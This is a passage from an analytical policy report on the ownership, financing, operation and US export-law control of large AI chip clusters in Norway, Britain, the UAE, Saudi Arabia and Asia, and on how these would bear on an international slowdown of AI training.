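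Nvidia supplies Nscale's chips, owns shares in the company and lends it money. Rijo reports that after Nscale's listing, Nvidia alone will hold a class of shares without votes, while every ordinary share will carry one vote. Nvidia also committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing that Nscale agreed in September, which can later turn into shares. Nscale told investors that Nvidia has no obligation to give it priority, good prices or early access to new products. Nvidia therefore has a great deal of commercial influence over Nscale's growth, but none of these terms lets it log in to a cluster or choose the tenant.

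The filing mentions export rules mainly as a business risk. According to Faisal, Nscale said in November that it was reviewing its ties to an unnamed company on a US trade blacklist. The Financial Times separately identified two suppliers to Glomfjord as subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese technology group that is on the blacklist, though neither subsidiary is. If Nscale had to drop a supplier that also provides repairs or spare parts, US trade policy could affect a cluster in Norway without any order to its operator.

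### Lenders' claims on the chips

According to Dina's account of the amended filing, Nscale's debt grew from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. Lenders may not have a claim on chips for all of it. The total may include the first $2.36 billion of the convertible financing, which closed in late September. That would leave about $3.1 billion of other debt, more than twenty times the June figure.

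| Loan to Nscale | Lenders | What it finances |
|---|---|---|
| $105 million, June 2025 | Macquarie Bank as agent | 2,304 chips at Glomfjord |
| $1.4 billion, February 2026 | Funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx, with others | Clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK |
| $790 million, May 2026 | ABN AMRO, DNB, Eksfin, Nordea and SEB | Narvik data centre |

The February loan is a "delayed draw" loan, which the borrower takes in instalments as it needs the money. Nscale's total debt in June was less than a tenth of the loan's full amount, so the company had drawn little of it by then. A signed loan therefore shows what the lenders may later have a claim on, and their claim grows as the chips arrive.

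The loan also covers four countries. If the lenders hold a single security package over all the chips, the loss of one tenant in Portugal could lead to a default that gives them rights over machines in Norway and Britain. If each cluster has its own borrower and security, a default would give them rights only over the cluster concerned. Lenders often insist on separate borrowers for large projects, but it is unclear from the announcement whether Nscale arranged this loan that way.

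Nscale (2026) announced the $790 million loan for Narvik in May. The lenders had not yet committed a possible further $790 million, which would add 115 MW at about $7 million per megawatt. The first phase that Nscale and Aker announced in 2025 was to cost about $50 million per megawatt, and chips presumably account for most of the difference. The May loan therefore probably pays for buildings, power and cooling, while other lenders finance the chips. After a default, one group of creditors might have a claim on the building and another on the machines inside it, and neither could run the cluster without the other's cooperation.

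One of the Narvik lenders is Eksfin (Export Finance Norway), a Norwegian government agency. The host government therefore has a stake in the site as a creditor, as well as legal authority over it. Eksfin's share of the loan may be small, and lenders usually want the rent to keep coming in. During a slowdown, the Norwegian government might support an international agreement to leave chips idle while Eksfin wanted a paying tenant.

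Public registers help somewhat in tracing these claims. CorpSignals' *Nscale Operations (uk) Limited*, a copy of British company data, lists a charge on that company created on 8 May 2026. A charge is a lender's registered claim on a borrower's property, and this one is numbered as the second against the company. It was created three days before Nscale announced the Narvik loan, which suggests but does not prove a connection. The 54-page deed behind the entry should identify the assets the charge covers.

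### Sites that US companies own themselves

Google's site at Waltham Cross, near Loughton, is a much simpler case because Google owns the chips and its own lab is the likely user. Google could pause training there without negotiating with a neocloud, and no outside owner would be under pressure to find a new tenant for the idle chips.

Norway offers a closer comparison because it has clusters with US and non-US operators. CoreWeave owns its cluster in the south of the country, and Nscale is building one at Narvik in the north. Both have the same host government, and each one's tenant is, or may be, a US company. As in the invented example, the operator's nationality makes the difference once the tenant stops using the cluster. A US order could forbid CoreWeave to re-let its chips, but it might not keep Nscale from finding a new customer after Microsoft's lease ends.

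Nscale is still open to American influence because it has large US projects, US lenders and US customers, and wants to sell shares in New York. It might well comply with a request from Washington that had no legal force in Norway. But complying would be a commercial decision, and Nscale could refuse more easily if its US business shrank.

Records are less complete for sites in Asia. Oracle probably owns the chips at Batam in Indonesia, so an order to Oracle would probably affect the site. No similar prediction is possible for the DayOne site in Malaysia, which has seven times as much computing power, because neither the chip owner nor the user is public.

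### Administrative access and unpublished contracts

Ownership records do not show who can log in to a cluster. A tenant that rents whole servers (called "bare metal" in the industry) normally installs its own software and holds the passwords. The operator keeps control of the network and of the small separate controllers that can switch each server off or reinstall its software. In a managed service, the operator also runs the software that schedules jobs, so it has much more control over what the chips compute. The announcements about Narvik give chip counts and contract values but do not make clear which arrangement Microsoft has there.

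Whether Nscale provides a bare-metal lease or a managed service would matter on the first day of a dispute with Microsoft. Under a bare-metal lease, Nscale could cut Microsoft off but could not easily continue Microsoft's work. Under a managed service, Nscale's staff would already know how to run large jobs on the cluster, so they could bring in a new tenant faster.

The full contracts would show other terms that determine how long a pause lasts. Under a take-or-pay clause, the tenant would keep paying for chips while they sat idle. A right to sublet would let Microsoft pass the chips to another lab without asking Nscale. The contracts might also excuse a party that stops because of a government order, in which case it would matter whether a foreign government's order counted. Under US securities rules, companies must file their most important contracts but may black out some commercially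 sensitive terms, so the details above may remain undisclosed even after a completed listing.

The Brønnøysund Register Centre's company register entry, *NSCALE GLOMFJORD AS*, lists the Norwegian company's number, its address in the municipality of Meløy and its line of business, data processing and storage. A Norwegian court or ministry could use the entry to find out where to send an order, but not who rents the machines.

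A document that names the tenant may not identify the company behind it. The Macquarie loan agreement names Spring, a Singapore company, but neither the agreement nor Nscale's September prospectus mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times made Spring's connection to ByteDance public more than a year after the loan was signed.

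## Ownership and operating records for sites in the Gulf

The company that builds a cluster and the government that could seize it are separate in Norway and Britain but overlap in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, which leads the country's biggest AI project, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The host government could therefore get what it wants at a G42 site through ordinary company decisions, without passing a law or sending police.

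### Who does what at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned 1,000 MW cluster inside a planned 5,000 MW site, the UAE–US AI Campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced it in May 2025, with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. According to an Abu Dhabi Media Office statement quoted in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*, G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply GB300 systems, and Cisco would supply network connections and security. The statement gave no specific task for SoftBank, the Japanese investment group.

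Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is developing Stargate UAE, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), so it probably owns the buildings. Khazna previously belonged to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* reports that G42 now has the majority and that Khazna holds more than 70% of the national data centre market. Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* reports that the investment firms MGX and Silver Lake took minority stakes in April 2025. Silver Lake is American, but as a minority shareholder in the landlord, it has little say over what the chips are used for.

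It is unclear who owns the land. That matters less here than at a commercial site, because a dispute between the landowner and the builder would probably be between two parts of the same state.

The word "operate" is more ambiguous. Oracle's engineers might hold the administrative accounts while OpenAI submits the jobs, which is how a cloud company and its customer usually split the work. G42 would then be a landlord that probably also owns the chips. But if G42's engineers share the accounts, G42 might be able to keep the cluster running on its own. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the wider campus as "operated in partnership with several US companies", which does not rule out G42 staff among the operators. It is hard to tell which arrangement applies without the contracts.

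Cisco offered "zero-trust" security, in which the network checks every user and device at each request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. Cisco or another party could administer that system, and whoever does can admit or exclude users.

The Commerce Department also announced that the campus's computing power was for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Stargate UAE is the only part of the campus with a named user so far. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reported that G42 was in "deep discussions" with other US hyperscalers about the remaining 4,000 MW.

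### Whether the first 200 MW is running

In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, told a conference that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 and that more than 5,000 people were working on the site. By June, the target had slipped to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

Epoch AI still classed the site as under construction on 23 November. Its forecast that both buildings would be running in December depends largely on a comparison with another Khazna project, a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, north-east of Dubai. That project is more than a year late and also due in December. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expected the two sites to finish together. The war began three months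 later, which makes the December forecast weak.

The first phase was probably not running in late November, but Epoch had no recent satellite image and could have missed a building that had started operating without an announcement.

### OpenAI's service inside the UAE

OpenAI already runs a model on chips in the UAE, but this does not by itself show that Stargate UAE has opened. By August 2026, OpenAI let business and university customers there have their prompts and files processed inside the country, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. The service offered only GPT-5.2.

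The location and owner of those chips are not public. They could well belong to Microsoft, because it wrote in November 2025 that its chips in the UAE gave customers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A service for one country's companies and universities would be unlikely to need a 200 MW site.

Even this small service divides control between two countries. To run GPT-5.2 in the UAE, OpenAI has to load a copy of the model weights onto machines there, so the host government could at least seize the hardware that holds them. But Middle East AI News notes that login checks and request routing may run outside the UAE. OpenAI could probably lock out every user in the country without physical access to the machines there.

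Abu Dhabi's government has begun using the service for its own work. On 2 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* on a pilot in which OpenAI's models check food import applications against the emirate's rules. The pilot runs on chips inside the UAE and officials still make the final decisions, so for now they could go back to checking applications by hand. Also on 2 November, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools.

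A slowdown that covered only training would not affect these services. If a US order also cut off inference, the UAE would have a stronger reason to keep running the machines on its own, and that reason will get stronger as more departments depend on them.

### Microsoft's sites and its stake in G42

Microsoft put its UAE programme at $15.2 billion for 2023–2029. By its own breakdown, about $10.1 billion of that is capital spending on AI and cloud infrastructure, $1.5 billion paid for the G42 shares, and $3.6 billion covers operating expenses and the cost of goods sold. Microsoft was due to spend $7.3 billion, just under half of the total, by the end of 2025.

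By Microsoft's own count, only about a quarter of its licensed chips, or roughly 6,800 H100-equivalents, were in the country in November 2025. Microsoft has probably installed some of the rest since then.

That month Microsoft and G42 also announced a 200 MW expansion through Khazna. Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion* said it would start to come online before the end of 2026. The expansion has the same announced capacity as the first phase of Stargate UAE, but it may hold far fewer AI chips. The chips Microsoft was still licensed to ship are equivalent to about 19,000 H100s. At the power per H100-equivalent that Epoch expects at Stargate UAE, they would need about 15 MW. To fill the other 185 MW with AI chips, Microsoft would need many more licences than it had announced. Much of the space may instead be for ordinary cloud servers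 and storage.

The budget is consistent with that. Microsoft planned a little over $5.5 billion of capital spending in the UAE for 2026–2029, while Epoch puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW at $7.6 billion. The comparison is rough because Khazna may pay for Microsoft's buildings and Microsoft has since raised its plans. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in September that the company would invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). Smith would not break the sum down by country or project, partly for security reasons. The $10 billion presumably overlaps with the UAE programme, so the two totals cannot be added together.

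The two 200 MW projects have the same builder, but probably not the same chip owner:

| Role | Stargate UAE, first phase | Microsoft's expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Unclear | Unclear |
| Building owner | Probably Khazna | Probably Khazna |
| Chip owner | Probably G42, possibly Oracle | Probably Microsoft |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | Probably Microsoft |
| User | OpenAI | Microsoft and its cloud customers |

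Microsoft also has some influence inside G42. It invested $1.5 billion in 2024 for a minority stake and a board seat, which Smith holds. A director can see plans early and argue against them but cannot block them alone, and Sheikh Tahnoun controls the company. Directors also normally owe their duties to the company they direct, so Smith could not simply vote as Washington wished.

The contract that came with Microsoft's investment in G42 may matter more than its board seat. Although it is called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, its parties are the two companies, which drafted it in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It binds them to meet US standards on matters such as physical security, technology transfer and customer checks, so Microsoft could hold G42 to those standards under the contract. But Microsoft is not a partner in Stargate UAE, and it is unclear whether the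 agreement would give it any say over a cluster that G42 builds for OpenAI.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi government also backs its local developer, Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, through its Public Investment Fund. In September the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that Humain planned more than 6,000 MW of computing capacity in the country and considered itself on schedule despite the war. Humain was also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres.

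The $2.5 billion is a small part of what Humain's 6,000 MW target would cost. Epoch estimates that Stargate UAE's full 1,000 MW will cost $37.9 billion, and at that price $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 MW. Even if Humain borrowed several times that sum against it, the total would pay for far less than 6,000 MW, so the target is a poor guide to what Humain will have running in the next few years.

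Microsoft is one of Humain's US partners, but it has committed less to Humain than to G42. Smith described work in "selected areas" and ruled out a capital investment, so Microsoft does not expect to get a stake like the one it has in Abu Dhabi. How far a US order would apply to Humain's clusters depends, as elsewhere, on whether Humain or a US cloud company runs them.

The gap between plans and working machines is wide throughout the region:

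| Project | Announced | Progress | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 200 MW under construction | None confirmed by 23 November 2026 |
| Rest of the UAE–US campus | 4,000 MW | Talks with US hyperscalers | None known |
| Microsoft's own chips in the UAE | 81,900 A100-equivalents | All licensed by November 2025 | 21,500 A100-equivalents in November 2025 |
| Microsoft's expansion with Khazna | 200 MW | Due to start opening by the end of 2026 | None confirmed |
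| Humain | More than 6,000 MW | Raising an initial $2.5 billion | Unclear |

The announced power adds up to about 11,200 MW, or nine times Epoch's latest estimate for Colossus 2. The only working chips in the table with a public count are Microsoft's 6,800 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of Colossus 2's computing power. That count is a year old and covers one company, so the true total is certainly higher, but the announced power is still a very poor measure of present capacity.

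### What the Iranian strikes did to Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres on 1 March, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. On 15 September, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that it could not restore one of its three "availability zones" in the UAE, each of which is a data centre or group of data centres with its own power and network connections. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline.

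The AWS outage had lasted six and a half months, and no reopening was expected. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers in Bahrain and the UAE permanently lost data. Customers had to move their workloads to other regions, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

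Reuters counted one damaged data centre in Bahrain, whereas Haranas describes damage across several availability zones. Later strikes could explain the difference. The number of zones damaged matters because cloud companies build separate zones so that the others keep running if one fails. This may have partly worked in the UAE, where the permanent loss was confined to one zone, but it did not work in Bahrain.

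These were general cloud sites, so they are only indirect evidence about AI training clusters. A training run would be easier to protect than a cloud service in that a lab can copy its saved progress to another country and resume there. But a run that needs every chip in one cluster stops when that cluster loses power or cooling, while a cloud customer can spread a website over three zones.

Amazon's rights over its Gulf sites did not keep them open, even though the company had the passwords and the staff, and neither the US nor the UAE government wanted the sites to close. A slowdown agreement that relied on an operator's ability to keep a Gulf cluster running or idle would have to allow for a third country that could change that overnight.

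Smith said in September that Microsoft was keeping all the investments it had planned before the war and adding to them. By then there had been few attacks on the UAE since May, though other Gulf countries still faced threats.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the actual site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack during the war. The nearby US troops do not give the US government a right to enter the cluster, and their presence makes the area more dangerous.

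On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the campus plan. Its six sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.

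The new plan was not final, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision or how the plan would affect cost and timing. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review, which does not contradict the report.

The first phase of Stargate UAE should stay where it is, with extra protection against air attack. Reuters uses "first phase" for the project's full 1,000 MW, whereas other outlets use it for the first 200 MW. Under Reuters' definition, the one Gulf cluster that might rival the leading US sites by 2028 would stay at one site, and only the remaining 4,000 MW would be dispersed.

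Dispersing the rest of the project would make it less suitable for the largest training runs. Ten sites of 400 MW have the same total power as one site of 4,000 MW, but a lab training one model on all ten would have to link them over long distances. The sites could still serve finished models well. The project would also have more buildings, possibly with different operators and tenants, so a promise about one would be less informative about the others.

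Underground construction would also make the sites harder to count. Satellite images would probably still show power lines and cooling equipment, but estimates of the computing capacity inside would be rougher.

Hardening the sites also gives the host government more physical control over them. UAE forces would presumably run the interceptors and jamming equipment around the sites, and backup power and cooling would make a cluster harder for outsiders to shut down by cutting a supply line. If the same complex held Emirati military data, the government would be unlikely to let a foreign company decide when it closed.

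### What changes when the operator is American

Suppose a US slowdown took effect after Stargate UAE had opened, and that G42 had built the site and owned the chips while Oracle and OpenAI held the administrative accounts. The US could order both operators to end the training jobs, delete the model weights and refuse to set up new users, and their staff could perhaps do this from Texas or California. The pause would hold without G42's agreement for as long as only Oracle and OpenAI had access.

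G42 could respond by cutting the power, barring Oracle's staff from the building or withholding the next 800 MW. All of these would hurt its partners, but none would let G42 run computations. To do that, it would have to replace the US companies' software and accounts with its own or persuade those companies to hand over access.

A local operator would have much more control over the cluster. Suppose G42 ran it and rented it to OpenAI. Like Nscale at Narvik, G42 could let in another tenant after OpenAI stopped its jobs, perhaps within days if the contract allowed it. It could also act on a request from the Emirati government without a US company's agreement. Any new tenant would still have to meet any US export rules that applied to the chips.

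G42 is also better placed than most landlords to go from builder to operator. It calls itself a neocloud, and Khazna already runs 30 data centres in the UAE. Running a building is a different job from running a training cluster, but a group with both businesses would have some of the staff it needed. The property firm in the invented example would have to hire an operator.

G42, the builder, can probably build a bigger cluster by letting US companies operate it than it could by itself, because Washington is more willing to let large numbers of advanced chips go to a site that US companies run. G42 gives up day-to-day control but keeps the building and, if Epoch is right, the chips.

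The UAE would also have reasons not to force the issue. It promised to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, and any money it puts there will be within reach of US authorities. G42 would need Nvidia's next chips. These reasons would matter a lot in a pause of a few months, but less if the pause had no end date, because G42 would then be giving up years of rent on machines that were losing value.

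Khazna could shut Microsoft out of the building that houses its expansion, but Khazna would not own the machines inside. If the lease ended, Microsoft could reclaim its chips and, with the right permits, ship them elsewhere. At Stargate UAE, which has the same builder, the chips would probably stay with G42 when the operating agreement ended.

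## What US export law requires after chips have been delivered

Microsoft would need permits to move its chips out of the UAE because US export law still applies to advanced chips after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's end user or end use within the same foreign country, which can happen without moving the item.

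If Nscale shipped chips from Narvik to Saudi Arabia, that would be a reexport. If it left them in Narvik and sold them to a Norwegian company, that would be an in-country transfer.

The EAR apply even to chips that have never been in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips. The "foreign direct product rule" extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with certain US technology or software. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it revised its controls in November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US export law therefore applies to Nvidia chips in Narvik or Loughton, whoever owns them.

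US export law often requires very little of the owner after delivery. A transaction needs a licence from BIS only if the type of chip, the destination, the user or the use triggers a specific requirement.

### Which countries and companies need a licence

The EAR sort countries into groups. For advanced chips the important ones are D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile-technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China).

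Until November, the EAR formally required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. But BIS enforced this only for countries in the three D groups, except close partners, and for companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. It described that policy in July in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The November rule removed the worldwide requirement, kept the narrower one and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China.

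| Country | Example | Does a new shipment of advanced chips need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Britain, Portugal | Narvik, Loughton, Sines | Usually not |
| Indonesia, Malaysia | Batam, DayOne Nusajaya | Yes, unless the recipient or its parent is based in the United States and the exporter files reports |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Yes |
| UAE | Stargate UAE | Yes, unless BIS has approved every recipient |

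Saudi Arabia is in group D:4, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) also lists Bahrain as a restricted destination. The exemption for US companies covers only the five newly added countries, so a US cloud company could send chips to its own site in Indonesia without a licence but would need one for Saudi Arabia.

BIS attaches conditions to export licences, but most shipments to Norway or Britain do not need one. For those shipments, it cannot require the buyer to report its tenants or admit inspectors, though it could require both of a Saudi buyer.

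The new requirement for Malaysia could help identify who owns the chips at DayOne Nusajaya, the large site whose chip owner is not publicly known. Anyone who wants to send additional advanced chips there will have to tell BIS who is receiving them or show that the recipient is American. However, BIS does not normally publish licence applications, so the recipient's identity may not become public.

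Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to a company with a Chinese parent, whatever country the company is in, including Singapore and the UAE. Some exporters seem to have thought that BIS dropped this requirement in 2025. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it had not, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

BIS also has an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods. In September 2025 it extended the requirement to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”*, 2025), but it soon suspended the extension as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. If the extension is back in force, it may cover the two Inspur subsidiaries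 that supply Glomfjord. Nscale could still buy from them, but it might need a licence to hand them its Nvidia chips for repair.

### What a licence can require after delivery

A company that needs a licence to get the chips has to accept BIS's conditions, and some of those conditions govern what it does with the chips after delivery.

Microsoft has not published the full terms of its UAE licences. It said in November 2025 that it had to meet strict cybersecurity and national-security conditions to get the licences the Biden administration granted. In December 2024 Axios reported that one licence required Microsoft to bar from its facility anyone who was from an arms-embargoed country or on the Entity List.

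In November 2025 the Commerce Department also authorised the Saudi company Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, on the condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Each GB300 has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so the maximum is equivalent to about 87,500 H100s, or 6% of Colossus 2.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also vet a data centre once instead of examining every shipment. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) opened the Validated End User programme to data centres in specified countries. An applicant has to describe its security, its customers and how it keeps out unauthorised users. If BIS approves the applicant, suppliers can send it chips without individual licences, but the applicant has to file reports and accept on-site reviews.

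These conditions fall into six broad types, and most would help only indirectly in a slowdown:

| Subject | Typical duty | Likely use in a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Guard the site and control who enters | Makes theft of chips harder |
| Cybersecurity | Protect accounts, networks and stored models | Makes it harder for an outsider to take over the cluster |
| Staff | Keep out people with specified foreign ties | Reduces the risk of an insider helping a banned user |
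| Customers | Check who is renting and refuse banned users | Could keep out some replacement tenants |
| Reporting | Tell BIS where the chips are and who uses them | Could reveal a new tenant |
| Inspection | Let US officials visit | Could confirm that the chips are still there |

None of these duties limits how large a model an approved customer may train. An inspector could count the racks and perhaps see from the power meters that they were busy, but would need data from the operator to learn whether the chips were training a model or running one.

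BIS can write more specific terms. In January 2026 it set terms for exporting chips of Nvidia's H200 class to China (Federal Register, 2026). Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers, and the recipient must screen remote users. These terms limit quantity and access, but they show that a licence can include a numerical cap.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

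In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing of advanced chips to the whole world. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treated groups of countries differently. Many countries would have had a national limit on computing power, while approved data centre companies would have had their own allocations. BIS said in guidance that the owner of the chips should apply for approval, which at a site like Narvik would probably have meant Nscale and not Microsoft. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026.

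### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The customer received the results of a computation but no chip, so BIS did not count the service as an export. ByteDance's subsidiary Spring could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Glomfjord.

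The new rule keeps most of that view and regulates the chips used to provide the service. Since 19 November, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to a Chinese company. The same applies to customers from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and to subsidiaries anywhere whose parent company is in one of those places.

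"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100, the calculation is:

1. One chip has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
2. The threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips.

The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, or about 0.05% of Colossus 2's computing power. Even at 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold covers customers who could not train a frontier model in any useful time. Spring's 2,304 chips at Glomfjord have about seven times the threshold's computing power.

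BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one. A Chinese customer could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and stay below the threshold. This arrangement could work for serving finished models. To train one model across the sites, the customer would have to connect them, and their combined computing power might then count towards the threshold.

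### Who has to apply, and for which chips

Before delivery, the company shipping the chips is responsible for applying for any licence required. Afterwards, that duty can fall on the owner of the chips, the operator of the data centre or another party making the transfer, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). At Glomfjord, Nscale probably has to apply, whether as owner or as operator. Where one company owns the chips and another runs them, the two would have to work out which of them applies.

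The rule covers installed chips in two situations, one of which is a change of use. If a data centre that has served only European customers starts providing a Chinese company with computing power above the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale.

The other is a service that began before the rule. A data centre already providing that much power to a Chinese company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions".

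The wording suggests that BIS expects companies to comply mainly to avoid losing access to new chips. BIS may also doubt how far it can punish companies for a service that was legal when it started. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so a company might challenge them in court.

An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance uses such systems to select videos on TikTok. If Spring used its Norwegian chips only for that, it might qualify, but if it also used them to train a chatbot, the exemption presumably would not cover the training. Someone would have to check what the chips were computing, which is hard for a provider that rents out whole servers.

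BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese tenants outright. The rule is also interim. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or how it adds up linked sites.

### Whether BIS could stop an approved owner from training a larger model

Under current rules, BIS can stop some users from accessing a cluster, but it generally cannot stop an approved owner from training a larger model on chips it already has. In the table, the Norwegian site received its chips without a licence, and the Saudi site received them under a licence with conditions.

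| Event after delivery | Norway | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| The same user trains a larger model | No new licence | No new licence, unless the existing one limits this use |
| A European lab replaces a US lab as tenant | No licence | Depends on the customer conditions |
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s | Licence, unless exempt | Licence, unless exempt |
| The owner sells the chips to a local company | Usually no licence | Licence |
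| The owner ships the chips to China | Licence | Licence |

Suppose Microsoft paused training at Narvik and gave up its lease, and Nscale offered the space to a French lab outside the slowdown. The French lab could train the largest model the cluster could support without US permission. But Nscale would need a US licence to offer the same space to ByteDance. The export rules would therefore prevent training from moving to Chinese labs during a slowdown, but not to labs in allied countries.

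A host government might also be able to take over a cluster without breaching the licence rules. In Norway, transferring the chips to a public agency would normally require no licence. Since July the same has been true for UAE government agencies, but a transfer to a Saudi agency would require one.

BIS could try to close the gap with a new rule that made training above a certain size a controlled end use. It has some precedent. The November rule counts a change in how a data centre uses its chips as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves or sells them. It also sets a threshold in computing power and treats recommender systems differently from other AI. In May 2025 BIS warned that chips used to train models could need a licence if the exporter knew the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an embargoed country. But these restrictions all depend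 on a particular foreign user or a military purpose, whereas a general limit on training would also apply to acceptable users doing ordinary commercial work.

BIS could at least move quickly. It filed the November rule on the 16th, and the rule took effect three days later because export-control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the list of five that now need licences, after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. In principle, Norway could be added within days of a decision to slow down.

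Adding Norway would mainly affect chips that had not yet arrived. BIS could then write a training limit into each new licence, which a company would have to accept to get the chips. The exemption for US companies would still apply, so the requirement would cover Nscale but not CoreWeave unless BIS also changed the exemption.

Chips already installed in Norway are harder to control because the EAR regulate transactions. If the owner stays the same and keeps doing the same kind of work, BIS would have to argue that a larger training run was a change of end use. That argument might succeed if the cluster had previously run finished models for customers, but it would be much weaker if the cluster had trained large models from the start, since the new run would differ only in size.

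BIS has a stronger case if the chips arrived illegally. The EAR forbid people to use, store, sell or service an item they know was exported illegally. The May 2026 guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice", which suggests that BIS thinks it could order some of them to stop. A violation could therefore let Washington make it illegal to run a whole cluster, but Washington could not use this rule against a cluster that Microsoft or Nscale had supplied lawfully.

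Even with a new rule, BIS would need to know when large training runs take place. It does not automatically receive a report when a run begins, and if it has issued no licence, it may have no reporting condition to rely on. A training limit would probably need a duty on operators to report large runs, much as Heim and colleagues proposed. Companies might comply to protect their supply of chips, but they could easily break a limit that nobody could check.

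### Penalties and the loss of future chips

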